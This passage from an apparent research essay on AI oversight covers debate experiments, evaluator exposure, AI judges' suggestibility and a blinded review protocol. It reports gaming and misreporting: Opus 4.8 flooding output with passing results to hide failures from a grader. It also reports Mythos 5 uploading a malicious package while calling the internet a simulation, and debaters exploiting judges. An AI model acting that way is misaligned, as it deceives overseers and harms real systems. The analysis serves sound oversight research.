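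Each kind had 448 sessions. The table shows people's accuracy before and after, and gives helpful and harmful flips as a share of all sessions.

| Judges and method | Right before | Right after | Helpful flips | Harmful flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 64.2% | 71.1% | 15.5% | 8.6% |
| Mainstream, consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% | 15.4% | 22.9% |
| Sceptical, debate | 62.0% | 69.0% | 17.6% | 10.6% |
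| Sceptical, consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% | 19.9% | 14.9% |

Overall, debate raised judges' accuracy from 63% to 70%, while consultancy left it at about 60%. The final gap between debate and consultancy was 15.2 percentage points for mainstream judges but only 4.7 points for sceptical ones, and the smaller gap could be due to chance.

Debate's advantage over consultancy came mainly from keeping judges from abandoning correct answers. Among mainstream judges, the two formats corrected about the same share of verdicts, but consultancy changed more than twice as many from right to wrong. Debate protected correct answers better whether judges had started with low, moderate or high confidence, but it did not correct wrong verdicts significantly more often at any of these levels.

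The two groups of judges began with almost the same accuracy, so a sceptical outlook did not make people much worse at judging these claims. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people with different outlooks respond to AI advice than of whether debate can correct a deeply held false belief.

Debate also made judges' confidence a better guide to their accuracy, with a Brier score of 0.231 compared with 0.335 for consultancy (lower is better). Judges were still overconfident after both, especially when they reported confidence above 80%.

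The final version of the study added human judges for claims about climate change. The published abstract of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports an advantage for debate of 4 to 10 percentage points across the two subjects. The advantage was 10 points on COVID-19 claims, so it was presumably smaller on climate claims.

### A consultant who is usually right

The advantage of debate in this experiment depends on how often the consultant was wrong. From the results that Rahman and colleagues report, people were right in about 84% of sessions when the consultant argued for the truth and 37% when it argued for a falsehood. If people responded in the same way to a consultant who was right with probability q, their accuracy would be

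accuracy = 0.84q + 0.37(1 − q).

At q = 0.5 this is about 60%, as in the experiment. At q = 0.7 it reaches 70%, the same as debate, and at q = 0.75 it is about 72%. An ordinary model that picked its own answer and was right three times out of four would therefore help people about as much as a debate did. People who knew the model was usually right would probably trust it more, which would raise their accuracy further.

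They would also catch fewer of its mistakes. Even with the random consultant, people rejected only 37% of its false claims, whereas debate judges were right 70% of the time. Whether debate is the better choice therefore depends on how much worse a missed error is than a false alarm.

But the 70% may not hold for claims that the model itself gets wrong. AI debaters are more persuasive when they argue for what they believe, according to *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025). If a model believes something false, the copy defending it may have an advantage over the copy defending the truth, in the cases where the judge most needs help.

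Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no public test with human judges and a leading model in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy. Their one-round version of debate did not beat it either, though they had not tested a full debate.

### Debates on unfamiliar subjects

The 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and ten subjects in science and technology that most people know little about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules) and supersonic aircraft. About half of the 507 participants began with a correct general belief about their subject and half with a false one. They chose between two specific statements, read a debate with three short turns from each side, and chose again.

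Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after debate, a significant improvement, and fell from 51% to 49% after consultancy. But the debate judges started well below chance. If many of them were guessing, their accuracy would have moved towards 50% when they answered again, even if the debate had no effect. With only about 90 judges, a final accuracy of 58% is also not clearly above chance.

Results from other participants make a real benefit more likely. People who read debates before discussing them in small groups went from 52% to 63%, although the increase was not significant after correction for the number of tests. Those who later discussed their debate with two AI models gained less, from 50% to 54%.

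The group discussions did not improve accuracy, which stayed at 62%. Combining people's separate verdicts worked better. When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and counted their votes, giving more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. The comparison with group discussion is rough because the votes partly reuse verdicts from the people who read a debate alone. Talking to each other may make judges' votes less independent and so less useful to combine, just as witnesses who compare notes can end up with the same false memory.

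Confidence also helped predict accuracy. Among debate judges who reported confidence of at least 75 out of 100, 74% were right, compared with 61% of all judges in that analysis. A developer could keep the confident verdicts and send the others for further review, though Rahman and colleagues found overconfidence, which is a reason to check that this approach works on the task at hand.

### Can an AI stand in for a biased judge?

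Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers also try to reproduce judges' biases in software. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o descriptions of their human participants, including age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19, and had it judge the same kind of claims. GPT-4o was right after 78.5% of debates with these personas and 69.8% without them, compared with 70.1% for people.

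An AI judge can be accurate without being a good model of the person it imitates. After debates, AI judges with personas agreed with the human verdicts 66% of the time, slightly less than AI judges without personas (68%). Two judges who were right 78.5% and 70.1% of the time would agree on about 61% of claims even if their mistakes were unrelated. The personas therefore reproduced little of the pattern in individual people's mistakes. They helped more in consultancy, where they raised agreement from 52% to 65%.

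Carro and colleagues instructed AI judges to hold true or false general beliefs and found that the effect of debate depended on the model. When the judges held a false belief, debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13% to 8% but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 4% to 20%. A developer who used only one of these models to predict how biased people respond to debate could reach the wrong conclusion.

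A good model of the judge would also help a dishonest debater. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues, who show that debaters can win dishonestly if judges make systematic errors, and suggest that a diverse jury might reduce the risk. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, telling the debaters about the AI judge's persona made little difference (78.5% accuracy, versus 77.3% when they did not know). But those debaters had not been rewarded in training for exploiting what they knew. Carro and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment in which debaters trained with an AI judge learned to exploit it.

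Studies of AI judges without personas have mixed results on how well debate works. Elasky and Nakasako found that it did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. When both debaters were wrong, judges tended to endorse whichever argument sounded plausible, and reading the debate made this worse. A later paper, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), found that debate beat consultancy once the judge was capable enough. An earlier version of that paper reports that the benefit came mostly from judges no longer accepting wrong answers, as with Rahman and colleagues' mainstream judges. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and removing the later rebuttals barely changed the result. If the same is true of people, a single well-informed objection could provide much of the protection in far less reading time.

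Debate may also become less reliable as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate, but success rates in all four games fell as the overseen system became stronger.

### What the judge knows, and what she learns

In a standard debate, researchers assign the sides, so the judge cannot just defer to the answer the model would choose. This protection disappears if she knows which answer that is. Recchia and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment with AI judges in which one debater argued for the answer the model would have chosen anyway. The judges did better than in open consultancy when the model was wrong and worse when it was right, with no consistent advantage overall. Recchia and colleagues suggest showing human judges the model's usual answer before the debate begins, to test how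 much debate still helps.

It is easy to hide the model's preference on an obscure question but hard on a question about the model itself, such as whether it is safe to release. Hiding the preference also does not give the judge an independent view of the evidence. If both debaters are copies of one model, they may overlook the same fact, and a judge who reads only their arguments will overlook it too. In the coding example, the opponent could win because it had read the log, and a debate between two systems that had seen only the agent's summary would not have helped.

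Recchia, Rahman, Carro and their colleagues all asked judges for a verdict or probability before the AI made its case, so they could tell which judges the AI had corrected. A developer who only needs a winner for training has no reason to ask, and so wouldn't know this. Asking might also change how judges respond to a debate, perhaps by making them defend their first answer. Comparing debate with consultancy cannot reveal this effect, because judges in both gave a first answer.

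Carro and colleagues gave each person only one debate to judge, so that earlier debates could not affect later verdicts. This makes their measurements cleaner but leaves out the experience of a professional judge, who might read hundreds. Their closest test of what people had learned was to ask some of them about a different aspect of the same subject straight after the debate. For example, someone who had read about US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s might be asked about an accident in 2000. These judges were right 58% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. Carro and colleagues still conclude that the benefit transfers to related questions, mainly because 58% is close to the accuracy of people who answered about the debated statement itself.

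None of these experiments with people brought judges back later to work without the AI, but existing data could provide a first test. Rahman and colleagues' 68 participants judged 896 claims between them, and Recchia and colleagues' freelancers each answered 48 questions in random order over several weeks, always giving a first view before they saw the AI's arguments. If those first views became more accurate, more confident or more like the model's over the weeks, the judges were carrying something over from one session to the next.

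## How are evaluators and red-team reviewers exposed to the models they assess?

Large AI companies test a model's capabilities and safety before releasing it, and publish the results in a document called a system card. These cards show that evaluators often rely on the company's own models, sometimes including the one being tested.

The best-documented examples come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and describes its methods at unusual length. In *GPT 5.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls OpenAI's card for that model stingy by comparison. Anthropic's evaluators may be no more exposed than anyone else's, since a shorter card doesn't show whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind use their models in the same way. Because the cards are disclosures rather than experiments, they show where contamination could enter an assessment but rarely whether it did.

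Some tests leave little room for a model to influence its judges. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes a contest in which red-teamers tried to hijack models by hiding malicious instructions in material the models would read. The organisers hid the models' identities from the red-teamers, although an experienced attacker might recognise a model by its style. In a similar test of web browsing, a program checked whether each attack had worked, so nobody had to rely on the model's explanation. Evaluators are more exposed to a model's influence when they read long transcripts or try to work out why it did something.

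### A model that helps to run its own tests

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) disclosed that staff under time pressure had used the model extensively to debug the software that ran its own evaluations, analyse the results and fix problems. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model, one with goals its developers did not intend, could use such work to influence how they measured it. It also warned that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

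Anthropic gave two reasons for thinking the risk was small. It believed its standard training was unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, and it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The second reason is partly circular, because the model may have helped run some of the evaluations behind that finding.

Passing an assessment is still some evidence that a model lacks dangerous goals, even if the reasoning is partly circular because the model helped with the tests. Suppose that 5% of models trained this way had dangerous goals, and that a sound assessment would expose 80% of those models and never flag a harmless one. A pass would lower the chance that a model had dangerous goals from 5% to about 1%. If a dangerous model could use its access to avoid detection in half the cases where the assessment would otherwise have exposed it, a pass would lower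 the chance only to about 3%. The numbers are invented, but they show why the model's involvement makes a pass weaker evidence.

Both of Anthropic's reasons concern deliberate sabotage by a model with long-term aims. A model could also distort its tests by accident, for example by "fixing" a check that had failed for a good reason, or just to finish a task. Anthropic found a case of the latter while monitoring Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026. An AI grader was supposed to keep the model working until its tests passed, but the grader read only the last 400 kilobytes of the session. Opus 4.8 opened the grader's script and concluded the grader was wrong to reject its solution. It then stopped writing the word "failed" and printed enough passing results to push the earlier failures out of the section the grader read.

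Anthropic says attempts to bypass AI graders are very rare, and found that Opus 4.8 showed less concerning behaviour overall than earlier models. The case still matters because the model changed what its overseer saw without needing a hidden long-term goal.

Evaluators' experience of using a model can also shape their verdict. Anthropic could easily rule out a dangerous level of skill at AI research if a model scored below certain thresholds, but Opus 4.6 had roughly reached them. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought that Opus 4.6, with the supporting software available now or soon, could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher or engineer at the company, though some thought it already could with powerful enough software.

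People who work with a model every day may notice weaknesses that a benchmark misses, but they may also have picked up some of the model's standards, as people did in the experiments with faces and invented diseases. Staff who had used the model heavily and staff who had barely used it could judge the same samples of its work. Comparing their judgments would give some idea of how heavy use affects judgment, though the heavy users might also differ in other ways.

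### An AI as the first reader

Evaluations produce far more text than people can read. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic's first review relied on AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. In August, staff found a set of transcripts that the review had missed while they were gathering material for an outside investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The models had internet access in those transcripts too, and the set contained the fourth incident.

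Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. At one minute each, a person would need about 77 years of full-time work to review them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Finding all four again is encouraging, but it is a weak test of how many incidents the search would miss. A search that caught only half of all serious incidents would still have a 1 in 16 chance of finding these four. AI agents had also found three of them in the earlier search, so they may have been easy for an AI to find.

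AI models also prepare material for human reviewers. While training Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts. Tools running on an earlier model, Opus 4.7, summarised them and rated each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour. Several researchers then read summaries and related transcripts. In a separate audit, AI investigators tested Opus 4.8 in about 1,300 scenarios, and AI judges scored its behaviour on several dozen scales. Across the alignment assessment, experts read hundreds or thousands of transcripts.

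The practice continued in Anthropic's November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An AI investigator examined each audit transcript with tools for studying the model's internal workings, and a judge scored the results. On 43% of the transcripts, the judge concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that the card still leaves unclear how common this awareness was and gives little idea of how it changed the model's behaviour.

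An AI that reads transcripts first protects people from the judged model's own account only if it replaces that account with something more reliable. If it doesn't flag a transcript, perhaps no one will judge that transcript independently. If it does, the person who opens the transcript already knows that another reviewer found something wrong, much like the fingerprint examiners who verified the Mayfield match after learning that a colleague had declared it. The flag makes her task easier and may help her catch problems she would never have had time to look for, but her verdict is no longer independent of the AI's.

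### When the model's explanation convinces its overseers

In the most serious of the four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public library of Python software. It repeatedly described the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning. In later tests by Anthropic, the company's new live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event caught the other incidents in the test but would have missed the PyPI incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated and the actions as causing no real harm.

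People at Anthropic had reached a similar conclusion. In a report on July 30, the company called the incidents closer to operational failures and wrote that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. In September, the company concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. It wrote that it should have "avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" when the only basis was what Claude had said. It said it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

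This looks like contamination in real oversight, but Claude's reasoning may not have caused the mistake. The staff also knew that the models had been told they had no internet access, and could have reached the same conclusion from that alone. To tell which explanation was right, Anthropic would have needed a second group of investigators who saw only the instructions and the models' actions.

Anthropic showed copies of Mythos 5 each result that the model had received from its tools, one at a time and without the earlier transcript. The copies judged 79% of these results to be signs of a real system. During the incident itself, the model clearly recognised incoming evidence as real after only about 1% of its actions, treated it as part of the simulation after 72%, and ignored the question of whether it was real after the rest.

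The model could recognise the evidence as real once it was separated from the story around it, as in blind re-examination in a forensic laboratory. A person who reads the transcript from the beginning sees the evidence in the same order and with the same commentary as the model did, so she might also fail to recognise that it is real, though nobody has tested this on people.

Anthropic also paused copies of the transcript at different points and asked the model questions, a method evaluators could use to compare open and leading questions. Asking "What's going on?" often produced a different answer from asking whether the model was connected to the real internet. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when the question came as a private note that the operators would supposedly not read, compared with 13% otherwise. An evaluator who asked only one version would have got a misleadingly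 clear answer.

AI graders classified many of these answers, and Anthropic could not check all of their work by hand, so it trusted comparisons between conditions more than the percentages themselves. Such a comparison may still be informative if the grader is equally lenient in both conditions. But if the model's reasoning can persuade the grader, the grader may be more lenient in one condition than in the other.

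### How a note from an earlier reader changes a verdict

The experiment by Brown and colleagues, in which a false note from a supposed expert overturned up to 40% of AI judges' correct verdicts, also helps explain why this happens. They had four AI judges assess each run three times without a note and three times with one, and took the majority verdict from each set of three. The note always contradicted the judge's original verdict. Three AI models then compared the judge's work with and without the note and classified the reason for each change from a correct verdict to a wrong one.

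In 75% of harmful flips by Claude Opus 4.7 and 67% of those by Claude Sonnet 4.6, the judge investigated about as thoroughly as before and reached the right conclusion, then reversed it to agree with the note. In the remaining cases, the judge invented support for the note or stopped investigating too soon. Those failures were more common among the two judges from other companies.

Telling a judge to investigate more thoroughly may not help. The Claude judges changed their verdicts slightly more often when they took more steps. Difficult cases probably take more steps and are also easier to get wrong, so the correlation doesn't show that investigating made the judges more suggestible.

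In further tests on Sonnet 4.6, notes that asserted a conclusion influenced the judge much more than notes that asked it to check something. Claims attributed to a domain expert had the most influence, and those attributed to an earlier AI judge had the least, though their effect was still substantial. Confident claims had more influence than hesitant ones, but even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the run overturned about one in ten correct verdicts. On four of the five sets of tasks, notes reporting a failure did more damage than notes reporting a success. An AI first reader that passes on a transcript with a confident "failed" gives the next reader this kind of note.

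Brown and colleagues tried four ways to protect Sonnet 4.6. The table shows how often a note still changed its correct and incorrect verdicts.

| Protection | Harmful flips | Helpful flips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| Instruction to distrust earlier verdicts | 5% | 12% |
| Evidence required for each requirement of the task | 16% | 19% |
| Guidance based on the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
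| Second check of every "fail" verdict | 16% | 29% |

The two most effective protections also prevented more than half of the helpful flips. Brown and colleagues wrote both knowing what kind of note the judge would see, so these protections would probably work less well against an unexpected influence.

The experiment shows how suggestible the judges are, but not how much harm an ordinary first reader would do, because its notes always contradicted the judge. If a first reader and a judge are each right about 80% of runs and their errors are unrelated, they will disagree on 32% of runs, and each will be right in half of those. If the judge responds as Sonnet 4.6 did, the notes will change 4.8% of its verdicts from wrong to right and 2.9% from right to wrong, raising its accuracy from 80% to about 82%. If the judge is also told to distrust earlier verdicts, its accuracy will be about 81%.

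In this example, showing the judge the first verdict makes the judge slightly more accurate but makes agreement between the two less informative. The same trade-off arises when people see an AI's answer before giving their own.

### When a detailed account makes an overseer too suspicious

An agent's account of its work can also make an AI overseer reject too much. *Beyond Accuracy* tested five AI overseers on 19 tasks, such as recommending a French restaurant in Nashville with good food, good service and reasonable prices. Each overseer saw the candidates, excerpts from real customer reviews and a recommendation that was either correct or broke exactly one requirement. The recommendation came with no account of how the assistant had chosen it, a short account, a detailed account, or a detailed account that also said the assistant had double-checked a particular requirement. When the recommendation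 was wrong, the requirement described as double-checked was the one it broke.

The overseers caught nearly every error, whichever account they saw. But when the reviews didn't include the restaurants' names, the overseers rejected 39% of correct recommendations with no account and 60% with either detailed account. Their sensitivity (d′) changed little, while their criterion (c) fell from −0.94 to about −1.6, which means they needed less evidence to reject a recommendation.

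The effect varied greatly between models. Qwen3-next-80b rejected 58% of correct recommendations when they came with no account, and 96% when they came with the account that claimed a double-check. It was also about as confident when it wrongly rejected a recommendation as when it rightly accepted one (94.4 and 94.9 out of 100), so filtering by confidence would not have helped. The changes in Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were small and not statistically significant.

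Missing restaurant names caused part of the problem. Adding them reduced Qwen's rate of wrong rejections with the longest account from 96% to 65%. The rest seems to occur because a longer account contains more claims, and some overseers treated a claim they could not confirm as a sign of error.

This result is the opposite of the finding that plausible explanations made AI judges accept more wrong answers, possibly because the overseer could always see the review that exposed the error, so a false account was unlikely to hide it. The restaurant experiment does not show what would happen if the overseer had to search a long log for that evidence.

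When an AI is the first reader, its false alarms take up the time of the people who check its flags. *Beyond Accuracy* calculates that, if half of the items are faulty, a detailed account is worth showing only when a missed error does at least about 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. If only 1 in 100 items were faulty, the figure would be about 1,500, because the account would cause many more false alarms for each extra error it helped to catch. That might be acceptable in a search for catastrophic behaviour, but not in a routine check of code.

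### Judges from the same family

Self-preference is an AI judge's tendency to rate its own outputs too highly. It matters because Claude models often judge other Claude models. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of whether Claude models gave a transcript a higher score when told that Claude had written it. For Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, the difference was less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. An older and smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, showed more favouritism.

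This is good evidence that the name "Claude" has little effect on the newer judges. But a judge might also prefer writing that resembles its own, even when it isn't told who the author is. That preference would raise the score with and without the label, so comparing the two could not detect it. Evaluators would need to compare the judge's scores for Claude and for other models with an independent measure of the transcripts' quality.

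Brown and colleagues found a hint that a model may favor its own work when judging it. Sonnet 4.6 changed its correct verdicts less often than Opus 4.7 did on two sets of tasks where Sonnet 4.6 had also done the work being judged. This may be because Sonnet 4.6 was judging its own work, but the two models could differ on those tasks for other reasons.

Judges from one model family may also share blind spots, even if they do not favour that family's models. In the audit of Opus 4.8, Anthropic used two investigators, Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7 with less safety training, and found that they generally agreed. This agreement makes it less likely that a quirk of one investigator produced the results, but it does not rule out a mistake that both would make.

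### Claude's reviews of Anthropic's drafts

Anthropic also has Claude check whether Anthropic's reports are honest. It asked Mythos Preview to review near-final drafts of the reports' alignment sections for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, and to say whether each draft misrepresented the internal findings or left out important concerns. Mythos Preview could read many of Anthropic's internal Slack channels, which contained most of the staff's discussion of each assessment, and could send other AI agents to look for particular information.

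When Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to review a section of the draft Opus 4.8 card, the model found information about its earlier review of the same section in the Opus 4.7 card and produced a very similar review "rather than working from scratch". Anthropic then told it to avoid discussions of previous reviews and listed places where it might come across them. Removing the old reviews from its search results would have been a stronger safeguard, because the instruction relies on the model to follow it.

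The published reviews were favourable but included substantive criticism. Mythos Preview called the Opus 4.8 draft broadly accurate, but noted that no evaluation specifically tested whether Opus 4.8 tried to game its training. This left a gap in the argument that the model's growing habit of speculating about its graders had not affected its behaviour. Anthropic agreed that it would ideally have better measurements.

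Mythos Preview found no material misrepresentations in the Sonnet 5 draft. It identified two internal concerns that the text did not fully reflect, one passage that was somewhat gentler than the staff's own wording, and a missing caveat that would have made Sonnet 5 look better. The review ends with a note that Anthropic had considered these points, but Anthropic does not report whether it changed the draft as a result.

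Claude revised its review after a short conversation with a member of staff about what the section was meant to cover. The first version had raised two other concerns. It said the draft left out two declines in how the model followed guidelines on messages to suicidal users, which Anthropic considered outside the section's scope. It also said the draft covered too little about the model leaking confidential information without being asked, but Claude dropped this concern after looking further and finding no overall increase in such leaks. Both changes may have been right, and Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing them. But it published only the revised review in full, so readers cannot compare the two versions.

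Such a review is most useful for its specific criticisms. Claude can search far more internal discussion than a busy colleague. Readers with access to the same documents can check whether an omission it reports is real, so Claude's independence hardly matters for these criticisms. It matters much more when Claude finds nothing wrong, because readers then have to trust that it would have reported a problem.

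The review was also limited because Claude compared the draft with what Anthropic's staff had discussed, not directly with how the model had behaved. If the model's account had misled the staff, a draft that faithfully reported their views could still pass. Anthropic's July statement about the cybersecurity incidents might have passed such a review for this reason.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes another review by a Claude model, this time Mythos 5, one of the two models at the centre of the report's misalignment assessment. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Mythos 5 had access to internal messages, documents and code, and took 24 minutes. Its review began by acknowledging the conflict of interest, which gives readers reason to be careful but doesn't make the review independent.

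### Outside reviewers who start from the developer's case

Outside organisations can avoid some of these conflicts, but they usually depend on the developer for access and often begin with its written argument. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed that argument, using some non-public material from Anthropic. It first summarised Anthropic's case, then found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

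This shows an outside reviewer can read a developer's case and still reject it. It does not mean METR thought the risk was high, because an argument can be inadequate even if its conclusion is true.

Starting from a written case helps the reviewer, because the developer must state its assumptions and the reviewer can ask for the evidence behind each one. An outsider who started with nothing might spend weeks finding out which tests exist. Anthropic (2025) used the same approach in a pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would take harmful, misaligned actions, and published the report with reviews by an internal team and METR.

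However, the developer's case also directs the reviewer's attention, because it sets out which dangers matter, which evidence bears on them and how strong it must be. A reviewer can find a weak step in the argument by reading carefully, but might not think of a danger that the argument never mentions. Fingerprint examiners who verify a colleague's match face a similar difficulty.

A reviewer who built a case independently would decide how the model might cause harm, and what evidence would show that the risk was low, before reading the developer's argument. She could then easily spot any danger on her list that the argument omitted. This would take longer, and she would still need the developer's data. She might also miss dangers that the developer had found, so the developer's argument would still be worth reading. Nobody has measured how much the order of these steps changes the conclusions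 of people who review AI risk reports.

METR's investigation of the cybersecurity incidents is designed to be more independent than a review of a finished argument. Under the agreement, Anthropic gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and Anthropic intends to allow as much time as METR considers necessary. Preparing for the investigation was enough to lead staff to the transcripts that contained the fourth incident. But Anthropic published its own explanation of the incidents before METR had reported, so METR's investigators almost certainly knew what the company had concluded.

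Outside tests can add evidence that the developer doesn't have. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the results of external testing agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the model was still far from replacing the company's research staff. That agreement is stronger evidence if the testers chose their own tasks and recorded their results before they learned what Anthropic had found.

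## What would an oversight protocol built on these safeguards look like?

Police forces and forensic laboratories control and record what a person learns before giving a judgment. A developer could do the same for the people who review an AI agent's work before release. The table lists the steps of such a protocol and where researchers have tested each one. Nobody appears to have tested the steps together, in AI or any other field.

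| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| A case manager decides what each reviewer sees | Forensic work only: context sways examiners, but no experiment has isolated the manager's role |
| Reviewers see materials in a ranked order, with the AI's account last | People using AI: order matters for some judgments. The ranking method is untested |
| Reviewers record a verdict and their confidence before each release | People judging an AI's answers: protects the first verdict, but not reliably the final one |
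| Reviewers give reasons for every change, within limits | Untested |
| Software records everything the reviewer saw | Interview work only |
| A second person reviews a sample blind | Forensic work only: a colleague's verdict sways examiners who know it |
| Seeded cases measure how many failures reviewers catch | People judging AI, as a measurement. Any effect on vigilance is untested |
| Debate judges do not learn which side the model favours | Untested on people |

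### Parts that AI evaluators already use

Some recent AI evaluations already blind their reviewers. *EvoCowork* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks for AI agents, automatically sorts the agents' failures into categories. To check the sorting, human reviewers label cases without seeing the automatic category. Two people label each case separately, and a third settles disagreements. The reviewers do see which check the agent failed, so their labels are independent evidence about the type of failure but not about whether the agent failed.

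*Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026), a security evaluation of AI agents, hid more information from its reviewers. Two reviewers assessed 96 records without knowing which model had produced them, what kind of attack it had faced or what the automatic grader had concluded. They agreed on all 96, which suggests that the criteria were clear, though the verdicts could still be wrong. Both projects show that blinding is practical, but neither compared its reviewers with others who had seen the hidden information, so we can't tell from them how much blinding helps.

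An oversight protocol needs to do more than keep reviewers apart from each other, because the same AI reasoning can sway them all. In *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026), two staff members reviewed an agent's 507 findings about the impact of scholars' research. Neither saw the other's ratings, but both saw the agent's reasoning beside each finding. A finding counted as usable only if both reviewers accepted or edited it, and the paper calls the resulting rate a conservative floor. If the agent's reasoning swayed both reviewers, that rate is less conservative than it looks. Requiring them to open each finding's source before recording a decision may have limited this influence.

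A 2024 paper by Casu and colleagues, cited by Oberlader and Verschuere, also applies Linear Sequential Unmasking-Expanded (LSU-E), the forensic method of ranking information, to the neighbouring field of deepfake detection. Examiners in that field decide whether an image came from an AI, not whether an AI did its job properly.

### What the case manager holds back

The case manager reads everything about a run, including the agent's summary and any automated flags, and decides what the reviewer will see. This makes her a poor judge of the run. *Biased and Biasing* gives the example of a crime-scene investigator who later compares the fingerprints she collected, bringing everything she learned at the scene into the laboratory. The case manager should therefore give no verdicts. She should also send material to the reviewer through the review software, since a remark in conversation could reveal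 what she thinks.

Some information should never reach the reviewer. Quigley-McBride and colleagues suggest ratings for information in forensic work, in which knowing that a result is key to someone's case scores the maximum of 5 for both biasing power and irrelevance. A reviewer who knows that a product launch depends on her verdict is in a similar position. The case manager can withhold the launch date, the name of the model and the number of runs that have passed so far. A long series of passes could lead the reviewer to expect another, and people tend to miss rare things.

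The case manager could introduce bias of her own by leaving out the one file that shows a failure. To limit this, the team should write the rules for withholding material before anyone opens a transcript, and let reviewers ask for more. The software should log each request.

The overseer should choose transcripts at random, or review all of them, rather than rely on automated flags to find the bad ones. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), the automatic check on an agent that handled transactions flagged none of 100 test rounds as a failure, but people who reviewed the same rounds confirmed 23 distinct defects.

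### The order of release

For a coding agent, a ranking by objectivity, relevance and biasing power might produce three releases:

1. The task, the final files, the commands the agent ran and what the tools returned.
2. The agent's written reasoning, its messages and its final summary.
3. Automated verdicts and the verdicts of other reviewers.

The case manager should sort text by who wrote it, not by where it appears. An agent can print "all tests passed" in the same window as real test results and make claims in code comments, so removing only its final summary would leave many of its claims in view. When Brown and colleagues put their misleading note mid-transcript, as if the agent had written it, the note still influenced AI judges about half as much as it did in the judges' instructions. It is safer for the evaluation team to rerun the tests and show the reviewer those results.

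Order probably matters more for some runs than for others. In the forensic experiment on gunshot deaths, people followed the context whether they saw it before or after the autopsy. *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making* suggests that order makes little difference when the autopsy reveals very little or clearly settles the question. By analogy, controlling the order should help most with runs where the log is informative but leaves room for interpretation.

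A more basic objection is that the model's prose is often the work under review. Nobody can judge a legal memo, a piece of medical advice or a refusal without reading it. Forensic examiners face the same problem when the evidence contains biasing information, as when a handwriting sample describes the crime. *Biased and Biasing* recommends separating that information from the evidence where possible. For instance, a pathologist can't avoid seeing the race of the person being examined, but a colleague who doesn't know it can assess the X-rays.

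A team reviewing a legal memo could do something similar. One person checks each citation from a shuffled list, without seeing the argument around it. Another writes down what a good memo must contain before opening this one. This procedure is stricter than the evaluation tool Dietz describes, where experts choose their criteria while reading AI-written answers. A third person reads the whole memo and gives an overall verdict, without knowing which model wrote it or how an automated judge scored it. That verdict will not be fully independent, because a well-written memo may persuade the reader for the wrong reasons.

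When reviewers have to see an automated verdict before giving their own, the team can at least disclose that. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) had a clinician answer 70 questions about AI-written medical notes and the automated checks on them. The items in one section showed the automated rejection and the reasons for it, so the project marks that section as impossible to blind and treats the answers as endorsements. A release report could likewise distinguish verdicts that people reached independently from those they endorsed.

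### Verdicts from people who may not understand the work

Before each release and again after the last one, the reviewer records "pass", "fail" or "can't tell", along with her confidence from 0 to 100. The software timestamps and locks each entry. The "can't tell" option keeps guesses out of the record. The clinician who checked the medical notes had a similar option for some questions.

If an agent has rewritten a compiler, however, most reviewers may choose "can't tell" every time. Commit before reveal doesn't help a reviewer who hasn't formed a view. She may need an explanation of the code before she can form a view, and the agent that wrote the code is often the easiest source of one.

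Another engineer, or a different AI, could help reviewers by describing what each changed file does without saying whether the change works. Search tools and a glossary would also help. In the word-puzzle experiment, exploration tools barely shifted people's threshold when no AI recommendation came with them. Brown and colleagues found that a note that named a source but made no claim affected their AI judge no more than irrelevant text of the same length. A neutral description of code contains much more information than such a note, so someone should test whether it sways human reviewers.

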